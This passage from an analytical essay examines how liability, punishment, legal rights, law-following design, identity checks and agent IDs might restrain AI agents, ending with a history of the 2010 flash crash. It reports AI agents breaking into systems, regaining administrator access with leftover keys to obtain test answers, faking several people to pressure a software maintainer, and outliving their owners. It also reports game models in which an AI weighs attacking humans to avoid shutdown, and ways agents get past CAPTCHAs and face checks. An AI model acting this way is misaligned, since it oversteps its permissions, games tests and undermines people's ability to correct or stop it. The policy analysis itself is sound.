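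Becker's model suggests a cheaper remedy, which is to raise the penalty when the chance of catching an offender is low. He observes that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but tended to punish them severely. In the example, a court could make up for a 30% tracing rate by making the developer pay 3.3 times the damage. But a start-up with $5 million cannot pay $33 million, so the higher penalty would mainly affect rich companies.

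Insurance can weaken the incentive further. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants at an August 2025 meeting in Cambridge were optimistic about adapting the rules that make employers pay for their employees' wrongs. Sceptics replied that insurers will pay many of the claims, so liability will improve safety only if insurers can price the risk or reduce it themselves. In cybersecurity, a similar field, insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much. If the developer in the example paid the same premium with or without precautions, it would save nothing by taking them, however good the tracing was.

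Fairness also limits how much a court can blame the owner. The workshop report mentions agents that use criminal means to carry out an innocent command. It may be unjust to hold the principal fully responsible when the agent behaves so much worse than the principal did. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a company whose founder gives a team of AI agents their initial instructions and then leaves them to run the business without supervision. It would be difficult to hold the founder liable for everything the agents do.

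Abbott and Sarch would name a "Responsible Person" for each AI system in advance. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier by default. Otherwise it would be the owner, developer or user, in that order. That person would have a legal duty to supervise the system, and neglecting the duty would be a crime. This would solve the problem of missing intent, because the court would judge a person's failure to supervise and would not need to find anyone who wanted the break-in.

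### Punishing the AI itself

Hallevy goes further and argues that an AI that meets every element of an offence should itself be convicted, because courts already convict corporations, which have no minds of their own.

The philosopher Peter Asaro objects that punishment deters only those who can see that their own choices resemble ones others were punished for. Abbott and Sarch agreed in 2019 that the AI systems of the time would not respond to punishment. The objection is weaker now, because a language model can read about a conviction and recognise a similar case. But punishment still gives an agent no reason to obey if it takes away nothing the agent cares about.

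Abbott and Sarch think punishing an AI could instead deter the people around it, because an owner whose valuable system is destroyed by a court loses the income from it. Deleting one running copy of a model costs the owner almost nothing if they can start another in a minute, while a ban on the whole model might cost them billions. A fine would deter the owner just as effectively and would not require prosecuting the AI.

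Abbott and Sarch cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that taking revenge on robots may also give psychological satisfaction to the people they harm. Abbott and Sarch worry that punishing AI systems for this reason would reward demands for vengeance and imply that the systems are responsible in the way people are. How much the public wants such punishment is also unsettled, and *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) covers open questions about it.

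Abbott and Sarch ultimately reject punishing AI, although they think a coherent case for it is possible. Courts would need a new account of a machine's guilty mind, and legislatures would have to give AI systems some form of legal personality, which could gradually expand their rights. Modest changes to the laws that apply to people would achieve much the same with less disruption. Convicting an agent that does not care about being convicted would be an inappropriate response (level 2 naivety).

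### Giving agents something to lose

To address the same problem, Salib and Goldstein would give highly capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They want to protect people by giving these systems a reason to remain peaceful, and do not claim that the systems are conscious.

They model the conflict as a game in which humans and an AI with different goals each decide whether to attack the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative numbers, and only their order matters.

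| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and the humans face a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking instead of 0. If they don't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

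A right not to be switched off would be a fragile solution. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI has this right but must work for humans. Obeying is worth 1,500 to the AI and fighting is worth 1,000, so it obeys. If obeying were worth only 900, it would fight. Humans might also stop honoring the right later, when AI systems became more capable.

Trade is more promising because both sides gain from it. People might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment, and make another deal the next year. If future trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side, each does better by keeping the peace than by launching a surprise attack on a peaceful partner. But if trade raises only the payoff from peace, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000) than by waiting (0). Rights would make peace possible, but each side would still have to trust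 the other not to attack.

An agent that owns property also has something to lose, so Becker's formula again includes a penalty. If a court could seize $500,000 from the agent, a 0.2 chance of losing it would be an expected penalty of $100,000, which outweighs a $50,000 gain from a break-in. If the agent owned only $100,000, the expected penalty would be $20,000, less than the gain. But an agent might hide its money, or use it to rent servers that no court could reach, so owning property could also make it harder to stop.

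Salib and Goldstein concede that these rights would not solve every problem and that a different model of the conflict could give different results. The proposal also suits only AIs with lasting goals that they can pursue through trade. OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test, so a bank account would have given them little reason to stop.

### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's group would rather have developers build agents that refuse to break the law than rely on threats. These agents would refuse even when their principal orders them to break the law or when breaking it would help them carry out a lawful order. The law would impose duties on them without giving them rights. The group writes that although we blame the stabber and not the knife, if a knife could perceive a murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

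They compare an ordinary agent to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. A loyal agent might do the same to protect its principal from penalties, but it has no fear of prison. Such an agent is especially dangerous in government, because officials often have legal immunity and the agent could follow an illegal order that a human employee might refuse. A law-following agent would treat the law as binding even if nobody could catch it. Neither *p* nor *f* in Becker's model would matter, because the agent would not consider the offence at all.

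AI systems are getting better at understanding the law. The workshop report says that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, while an earlier model earned no better than a B in 2022. Getting AI systems to obey the law is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make them reliably follow their developers' intentions, so an agent whose developer wants it to obey the law may still break it. They would require proof of good behaviour before an agent does high-stakes work. That would help with many agents, but a novel agent is most dangerous when its training to obey the law has failed without anyone noticing.

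Knowing the law is also not enough if an agent gets the facts wrong. A perfectly law-abiding agent could have made the same mistake as Mythos 5.

Other objections concern the law itself. Participants in the Cambridge workshop noted that people dislike perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws, and that somebody must decide whether an agent follows a law's wording or its purpose. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the idea's legal foundations and technical limits, using Spanish law as a comparison. The legal problems look easier to solve than the technical ones, since lawmakers can create a new legal category by passing a statute but cannot make training reliable by passing one.

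### What experts expected from legal measures

RAND asked 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy which legal measures could make an AI catastrophe less likely (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The study used the Delphi method, which collects experts' judgements over several rounds, in this case three. The participants assessed how desirable and feasible 11 categories of measures were. They were unsure about most of the categories, and by the end they had become more sceptical that most were feasible.

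Participants thought the most promising measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers could help sooner.

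Disclosure proved useful in 2026, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. But the study is weak evidence about how well any law would work. The experts judged feasibility as well as merit, so a strict rule could score badly because they did not expect Congress to pass it. They also answered in January and February 2025, well before the break-ins of July 2026 led to new bills and a lawsuit. And the study covered all kinds of catastrophic harm, including harm by people who use AI to make biological weapons, whom the law can still threaten with punishment.

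### Dogs, ships and agents without owners

Sceptics of the naivety view can reasonably reply that the law already deals with many dangerous things it cannot deter. If a dog bites a visitor, the court makes the owner pay, which gives owners a reason to restrain their dogs. If a toaster catches fire, the manufacturer is liable. A creditor can have a ship held in port, and anyone who wants it back must answer the claim. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that even a case brought against a thing is about people's rights and duties, and that the old practice of prosecuting animals now baffles us.

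The police can also seize an AI program without deciding whether it had a guilty mind. In 2015 a Swiss art project gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online market. Its purchases included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. According to Abbott and Sarch, the police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

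OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all had the power to stop their agents in 2026, and all three have money or a reputation to lose. Criminal law may be poorly prepared for agents like these, but the legal system as a whole may still be able to deter their owners. The main task is to give owners enough reason to watch their agents, which is a familiar problem with dangerous products.

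The reply fails when nobody can find an owner. In the earlier example of an agent that outlives the company that deployed it, the shopkeeper could win a lawsuit against the bankrupt company and collect nothing. Abbott and Sarch's default rule would make the supplier responsible if the agent were a commercial product. If one AI system created another, responsibility could pass back to the owner of the original. But they admit that their rule doesn't cover a non-commercial system with no owner, identifiable developer or user, a case they thought "perhaps only hypothetical". That case looks less hypothetical now that anyone can download a model capable enough to help investigate a major break-in.

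An ownerless agent is also harder to seize than a ship, which can be in only one port at a time. Copies of the agent may be running on several hosting firms' servers in different countries, and a court order in one country may not bind firms in the others.

A legislature could instead require the firms that rent out the servers to suspend any account for which no responsible person answers, since these firms are usually easier to find than an agent's owner. The firms would then have to verify that a real person is responsible for each account, and check again from time to time, because the original owner may have gone.

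## Identity checks that assume a human on the other side

Banks, phone companies and websites already run identity checks, usually once, when somebody opens an account. Hosting firms that had to verify their customers could copy these checks. Each check relies on something that people have and that its designers expected impostors to lack.

| Check | What it assumes | How an AI agent could get past it |
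|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Only people can do the task | It does the task, or gets a person to do it |
| Document and face check | The applicant has a body and genuine papers | It shows convincing fake images |
| Phone number | Numbers are scarce, so nobody has many | It rents virtual numbers |
| Company registration | A human director runs the company | It acts for a company whose director no longer pays attention |

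### How well the checks hold

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website makes visitors solve before they can continue, such as reading distorted letters or dragging a jigsaw piece into place. These puzzles still worked fairly well in May 2025. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) compared people with AI agents on 20 types of puzzle. People solved 93.3%, and every agent solved far fewer.

A year later the gap had narrowed. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on a clean page, 79% when the page was cluttered with distractions, and 62% of the harder versions. The two studies used different puzzles, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Developers have since released stronger models.

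Websites can make the test harder by watching how a visitor solves the puzzle. In one part of the study by Song and colleagues, a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with working through the task. Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight types of puzzle, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. However, most websites let visitors try again. *COGNITION* (2025) calculates that a model that solves just over 40% of puzzles at the first attempt will succeed within three attempts more than 80% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 45% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding within three.

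CAPTCHAs are unusual among these checks because their inventors designed them to stop programs rather than human impostors. Their failure is therefore an ineffective response (level 3).

Document and face checks are closer to level 2. A bank may ask a new customer for a selfie with a driving licence, or for a short video call. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that AI tools could already fake such a selfie. At the time, US government guidance suggested asking applicants on a video call to move their head or eyes, which exposes someone playing a recording but not someone using software to generate a face live. Persona (2026) advises organisations to assume that attackers will use high-quality deepfakes. This advice is a warning rather than a measurement, and Persona benefits from the worry because it sells identity checks. A bank can avoid the problem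 by asking customers to visit a branch, though this is less convenient.

A phone number is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. It shows only that somebody controls the number, and people can rent virtual numbers cheaply. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128 million a year in 2022. Asking for a number makes fake accounts more expensive but doesn't limit how many one person, or one agent, can have.

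Company registration can fail without any deception. In the earlier example of an agent that outlives the company that deployed it, a real director registered the company and opened the hosting account, and both records were accurate when she made them. Nobody asked her again, so this is a level 1 failure, and better detection of fakes would not have helped.

The same is true when people lend their accounts to agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords, and that consumer services may then struggle to tell the agent from its owner. The owner has already passed every check. (Readers who want to comment on the post must first solve a CAPTCHA.)

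### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, a group of 32 researchers from AI companies, universities and non-profits, propose a check that should not weaken as AI improves. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct human, which need not reveal who. It would work as follows:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a government. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has not already received a credential from it. Some of the evidence must come from the offline world, such as a passport that the applicant once had to collect in person.
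2. The person stores the credential on a phone, and the issuer keeps as little information as possible.
3. When a website asks for proof of personhood, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical demonstration that the phone holds a valid credential, and it does not reveal which one.
4. The website sees a pseudonym that is specific to that website. It can therefore count how many accounts the holder has opened and refuse someone it has banned. Two websites cannot work out that they share a customer, even if they and the issuer combine their records.
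5. The credential expires after a time, or the holder has to confirm from time to time that they still have it.

Suppose a forum allows three accounts per credential. Somebody with one credential and 10,000 email addresses can still open only three. If the forum accepts credentials from four issuers, the same person can get one from each and open 12. Adler and colleagues accept this looser limit because a single issuer for everybody would have too much power.

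The proposal relies on AI's inability, as of 2024, to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Neither ability depends on how convincingly an AI writes, talks or looks on a screen, so the credential should outlast CAPTCHAs and selfie checks.

### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID, formerly part of a project called Worldcoin. To get its full proof of humanity, a person has to visit an Orb, a device that scans the eyes. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company that led World ID's development. Adler and two co-authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, though the group states that the paper does not endorse any particular system.

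World ID announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, fewer than one in a thousand people worldwide. Adler and colleagues report that a rival, Proof of Humanity, had about 17,000 members in 2022. World ID has since expanded. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the sale will help bring it to Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. In October 2026 World launched tools for banks that combine cryptographic credentials with tests for a live face and checks on AI agents, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. People in more than 150 countries can download the app, but they still need an Orb to prove that they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. Fewer people can therefore get the credential than can download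 the app.

Several governments have objected to the collection of such data. By August 2024 some had restricted it, saying it broke local law, though some of those restrictions had already ended. Adler and colleagues also worry about systems tied to a cryptocurrency, such as World ID, because the issuer and holder then have a complicated financial relationship. If an issuer rewards people for signing up, some will do it for the money and care little about who uses the credential afterwards.

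The share of verified accounts that someone other than the original holder now controls would be a better measure of whether World ID works than sign-ups or partnerships.

### A real person who isn't there

A personhood credential proves that a human exists, but not that a human is acting. Its holder can lend it, sell it, or take a job passing checks for others. Bots already send CAPTCHAs to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each.

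Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to bots, to appear wherever a service sets no limit on how often someone can use a credential. They argue that with a limit, someone could still give a verified dating profile to an AI agent and tell it to defraud people, but one profile can do much less damage than thousands.

The strength of this reply depends on how many accounts an agent needs. Suppose people will rent out their credential for $20. An agent that wants 10,000 fake reviewers on a shopping site needs only one lender and pays $20 if the site doesn't limit accounts per credential, but it needs 10,000 lenders and pays $200,000 if the site allows one account per credential. An agent that wants a single account with a hosting firm pays $20 either way.

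Personhood credentials should therefore work well against an agent that poses as several people. The agent in the British tests that made up several people to pressure a software maintainer would have needed a credential for each of them. The credentials would do little against one agent with one account, and nothing against agents that break in without an account.

Renewal could be more useful than the original check. If the hosting firm in the earlier example had asked the director to confirm her credential every 90 days, the agent would have lost its servers within three months of the bankruptcy, unless it found somebody to renew on her behalf. Renewal would work only if the credential were hard to transfer, for instance because renewing it required the original holder's face or passport.

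A victim also cannot learn from the credential whom to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that legal claims against an agent's principal depend on knowing who the principal is, and that their system deliberately conceals this. A website could still suspend the principal. But a law requiring a responsible person behind every server would also have to require that person's name, which would sacrifice much of the privacy that makes the credential attractive.

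### Privacy and exclusion

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. A credential based on government papers would exclude them from any service that required it. In response, Adler and colleagues recommend having several kinds of issuer and keeping vital services open to people without a credential. They add that some of the 3.3 billion people who lack an official digital identity might gain access to services they cannot use today. How many people are excluded depends largely on whether the credential stays optional, and a service flooded with AI agents has a strong incentive to make it compulsory.

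Critics of governments may also fear that officials will trace what they write. The cryptography is meant to prevent this. Without the credential, websites that cannot tell people from AI may start asking everyone for a passport, which could easily be worse. Adler and colleagues mention a Chinese proposal to link online activity to people's legal identities. This is a good defense of the credential itself, but websites can still track people through their browsers, and a government could refuse credentials to its opponents. Readers might also dismiss anything an unverified person writes.

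The issuer could secretly create credentials for its own use. Audits and published code would make that harder. Competition between issuers would also help, although each additional issuer lets one person open more accounts. Credentials would also make bans harder to escape, including for people who broke a rule by accident.

### Why most rejected applicants are human

Sign-up checks have the same problem as the hosting firm's test for harmful accounts, which mostly flagged useful ones. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 sign-ups, 1% of them from AI agents, and its check rejects 90% of the agents and 5% of the humans. It would reject 9,000 agents and 49,500 humans.

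| | Sign-ups | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| Agents | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | 941,500 |

About 85% of the refused applicants are human, and 1,000 agents still get in.

The website could let everyone try three times. If failures were random, only about 124 people would fail all three attempts, but 2,710 agents would get through. In practice, people with poor eyesight or old phones who fail the first attempt are likely to fail the other two as well, so retries would help them least.

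In the table, every rejected agent also counts as a success, which is wrong if most of them are acting for customers. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 agents are harmful. The check stops 90 of those, and its other 58,410 refusals affect people and useful agents. A website in this position has good reason to ask whose agent a visitor is instead of whether the visitor is human.

### Identifying agents instead

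An agent ID is a digital credential that identifies an AI agent and links it to the person or organisation it works for. One way to present the ID is for the agent's operator to add a cryptographic signature to each web request, which the website checks against the operator's published key. Adler and colleagues suggest that agents may need something like HTTPS, the system that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right website. A shop that can recognise a customer's assistant can limit what the assistant buys, or block it without blocking the customer.

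NIST began work on identity checks for AI agents in 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show companies how to tell agents from people, limit agents' permissions, link each agent to a user and record what it does.

The August post, *Back to the Future*, explains why agents need their own identifiers. If an agent uses its owner's password, the records show only that the owner acted. The post also recommends credentials that expire quickly, because anyone who finds a permanent key can use it. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, when they regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. NIST is wary of asking a human to approve every step, since people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading.

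Progress on identifying agents has been slower than their spread. Forkast's *What is agent identity* reports that no single standard had been ratified by mid-2026. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents. NIST's proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, but the notice for a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the project as planned.

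Agent IDs mainly cover agents whose operators cooperate. Booth and colleagues restrict the first stage to agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a sensible place to start, but agents that have escaped or lost their owners belong to the group left for later.

IDs could still help indirectly. Adler and colleagues draw on an economic argument about voluntary disclosure, which holds that when honest parties can easily prove their honesty, anyone who offers no proof becomes suspect. Once most useful agents carry an ID, a website could reasonably block any clearly automated visitor without one.

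But a harmful agent would then try to look human, and agent IDs wouldn't make it any easier to find among the people. Suppose the 9,900 useful agents in the example identify themselves and no longer take the human check. The check now covers 990,000 people and 100 harmful agents. It refuses 49,500 of the people and 90 of the agents, so 99.8% of those it refuses are human, a higher share than before.

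An agent with a valid ID can also do harm. One reader of NIST's post pointed out that an agent may switch tools or hand work to another agent until nobody knows whether it is still doing what its owner authorised, even though every identity and permission is valid. Even then, the ID at least leads to somebody who can stop the agent and whom its victims can sue.

Services can guard against agents that carry no ID and pass as people by limiting what an account can do, whoever controls it. A hosting firm could cap the computing power of every new account, raise the cap only after a named person answers a call, and repeat the call every few months. A bank could delay large first payments to a new recipient. These limits would inconvenience some honest customers, but they would slow down a hidden agent even if every identity check failed.

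## The 2010 flash crash and rules for machine-speed trading

Stock exchanges already limit what a trader's program can do, whoever runs it. They tightened these limits after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American companies. Most of that value returned within about half an hour. The programs involved followed fixed rules, so they were much simpler than today's AI agents. But nobody ordered the crash, and it happened too fast for the existing safeguards to handle.

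### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May

The crash began in Chicago with the E-mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth about $50,000. Share prices tend to follow the E-mini closely, because when a gap opens between the two, traders buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the main findings of their staff's report. Five days after the crash Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, had given Congress the SEC's first account, as its chairman. Together they give this sequence:

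| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies is down 1.5%, partly over Greece's debts |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:42 | The Dow is down 3.9% and starts to plunge |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for the E-mini have shrunk to under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses trading |
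| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, down 9.16% |
| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule works badly when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, because volume rises even though no new investor wants to buy. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another and volume doubles, the program sells 1,800.

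In the last half-second before the pause, the E-mini fell by about 1% as several traders sold 1,100 contracts, according to Duffy (2010), who testified for the Chicago exchange. The exchange's software then automatically stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders.

The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Some professional traders had stopped offering to buy. Others had left "stub quotes", offers to buy at a cent or so that they never expected anyone to accept. An order to sell at the best available price executes even at that price if no better offer is left. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

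The five-second pause may deserve less credit for the recovery than it usually gets. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found that public reports of trades in a large index fund became increasingly delayed during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a warning label, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and his co-authors call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may have helped to clear the backlog.

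### Fast traders behaving normally

Kirilenko and colleagues used exchange records that showed which account made each E-mini trade. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These accounts did about 34% of all trading in the three days before the crash.

The high-frequency accounts could absorb very little of the selling. Their combined holdings were never more than about 4,000 contracts, while long-term investors' sales exceeded their purchases by about 34,000 during the fall. Traders who bought futures and sold shares took most of the difference, and their share sales spread the fall to the stock market. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency accounts also sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, and prices dropped further.

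However, the relationship between price changes and these accounts' buying and selling was much the same during the fall as on the days before, though it did change for slower intermediaries. A monitor looking for unusual behaviour by the fastest traders would therefore probably have found none. The fund's program also did what its users told it to do. The harm came from how the programs interacted, so testing each one separately might not have revealed the danger.

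### A trader in London

Almost five years later, prosecutors also blamed a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao. Police arrested him in April 2015 for spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. His program kept four to six very large sell orders in the market, always priced a few steps too high for anyone to accept. On the day of the crash, it changed these orders more than 81,000 times. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the orders made up 20–29% of all sell orders for the E-mini. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders.

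That falls short of causing the crash. His program's orders were gone by 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and withdrawing sell orders should, if anything, have eased the pressure. He could still have frightened buyers away earlier in the afternoon. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order and found that imbalances as far from the current price as his orders had little or no link to later price movements. They consider it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash and prefer the regulators' original explanation, a very large sale when traders were already nervous. But they can't rule out that some trading program reacted to his orders.

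Other details of the original explanation are in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues mention Nanex, a market-data firm, which argues that the fund's program only waited for buyers to come to it. Another study found that about half of the program's orders were the more aggressive kind, which sell at whatever price is on offer.

BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* describes US agents and prosecutors at the time of Sarao's arrest as "fairly naive" about electronic markets. Sarao showed them videos he had made of his screen and explained how to spot cheats. The government then reprogrammed its detection software, and prosecutors charged more than a dozen other people. Sarao had faced up to 380 years in prison, but a judge gave him a year of home detention because he had helped so much, as Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets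 no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports.

The authorities' failure to recognize spoofing (level 1) thus lasted years, and an offender had to correct it. Fortunately, regulators had put most of the new market safeguards in place by the time the culprit was arrested.

### Trading halts built for 1987

By 2010, US exchanges already had circuit breakers, which halt trading across all markets after a large fall. The exchanges introduced these after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. The volume of orders overwhelmed trading systems, payments between banks were delayed, and some exchanges closed without warning because too few shares were trading elsewhere. According to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998), officials wanted halts to be rare, to apply everywhere at once, and to give payment and credit systems time to catch up. The exchanges set the halts at one hour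 for a 250-point fall in the Dow (about 12% at the time) and two hours for a 400-point fall (about 20%).

By October 1997 the Dow was much higher, so a fixed number of points meant a smaller percentage loss. The first halt came after a fall of 350 points, or 4.54%. The SEC found little sign that the market had been running out of buyers, and pointed out that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, prices dropped again and a second halt closed the market for the day. The halts were an over-response, and in 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%.

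The new thresholds were of no use on 6 May 2010. The Dow came within about 90 points of a 10% fall, but after 2:30 p.m. only a 20% fall could stop trading. The rule also depended on a single index, so a company's shares could drop to a cent without triggering a halt. The shortest halt lasted half an hour, almost as long as the whole episode. The circuit breakers were an inappropriate response (level 2) because they suited a day-long panic among people, and this crash was over before their designers would have expected anyone to act.

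At least one old defence worked. The Chicago exchange's software already included an automatic five-second pause, which was fast enough. The New York Stock Exchange switched a share from automatic to slower, manual trading if its price fell by roughly 1–3% within 30 seconds, but orders could go to other exchanges that were still trading automatically. Schapiro reports disagreement about whether the slowdown attracted buyers or just sent sellers to markets with fewer buyers.

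Markets also crash without computers, as Schapiro pointed out. In 1987 people did most of the trading by hand, and the losses were far greater. But institutions had since learned to cope with that kind of crash, and by her account share trading generally ran smoothly even through the financial crisis of 2008. It broke down on an ordinary bad afternoon in 2010. This is the kind of difference we would expect if institutions handled familiar threats well but were naive toward unfamiliar ones.

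### How long each repair took

| Repair | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges cancel the most extreme trades | 6 May 2010 | Same day |
| Halts for single shares | Approved 10 June 2010, starting as early as the next day | 5 weeks |
| Halts for many more shares, and clearer rules on cancelling trades | Approved 10 September 2010 | 4 months |
| Market access rule | Adopted 3 November 2010, in force from July to November 2011 | 6 months to adopt, 14 to 19 to apply |
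| Limit Up-Limit Down | In operation from April 2013 | Almost 3 years |
| Rule on the reliability of exchanges' systems (Regulation SCI) | Adopted November 2014 | 4½ years |
| Consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders and trades | Brokers began reporting in June 2020 | 10 years |

Exchanges first responded with a crude rule, cancelling trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before the plunge. If a share had traded at $40 before the plunge, someone who sold it for $16 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not. The cancellations also penalised people who had bought during the panic, when the market needed buyers, and might make them less willing to buy in the next one.

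Four days after the crash, Schapiro met the heads of six markets and the brokers' own regulator, FINRA, and they agreed on the outline of a solution. In June the SEC (2010) approved rules that paused trading in a share whose price had moved 10% or more within five minutes. In September the SEC (2010) extended the rules to the companies in the Russell 1000 index and to some exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share.

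Regulators introduced these halts quickly because they were adapting a familiar tool. They acted before anyone had established the cause of the crash, because they only needed to know that no sound company loses almost all its value in three minutes. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators' full findings did not appear until 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

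The market access rule is better evidence of foresight than of learning, because the SEC had proposed it in January 2010. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without checking them first. High-speed firms had an incentive to avoid these checks because they slowed trading. *Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers to have controls that catch, for instance, orders larger than the customer can pay for. But brokers did not have to apply the limits on credit and capital until 30 November 2011, according to an extension notice, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2011). The rule therefore took full effect nearly 19 months after the crash, even though there had been a specific warning and a drafted rule beforehand.

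Limit Up-Limit Down replaced the single-share halts of June 2010, which took effect only after a bad price had occurred. It prevents such trades by keeping prices within a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For the most heavily traded shares, the band is 5% either way. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility* gives February 2013 as the planned start, but the rule began two months late.

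The slowest repairs needed new systems at a great many firms. The audit trail came a decade too late to help investigators of the May 2010 crash, who had to piece together more than 17 million share trades from a single hour.

### The repairs under stress

On 24 August 2015 share prices fell sharply as trading opened, and the rules adopted after the flash crash partly made things worse. BloombergQuint's *Circuit Breakers* counts more than 1,000 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded funds that day, about three per fund. A fund is worth as much as the shares in it, so when halts leave traders without a price for some of those shares, they have to guess the fund's value, and many would rather not buy. The fund's price then falls too far and triggers another halt. The official report on the 1987 crash had warned that uncoordinated halts destabilise the markets that stay open. Some of the disorder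 would have happened anyway, though, and we can't tell how much from the number of halts.

The market-wide circuit breakers had the opposite problem that morning and did not halt trading. By then they depended on the S&P 500, with a first halt at a 7% fall. The company that calculates the index used prices from each share's main exchange, and for shares that had not yet opened in New York, it used the previous Friday's closing price. According to an SEC staff note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, this probably made the published fall smaller than the real one.

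China fared even worse in 2016, when it introduced circuit breakers and suspended them after four days. Critics said the breakers worsened panic, presumably because investors who expect a halt hurry to sell before it starts.

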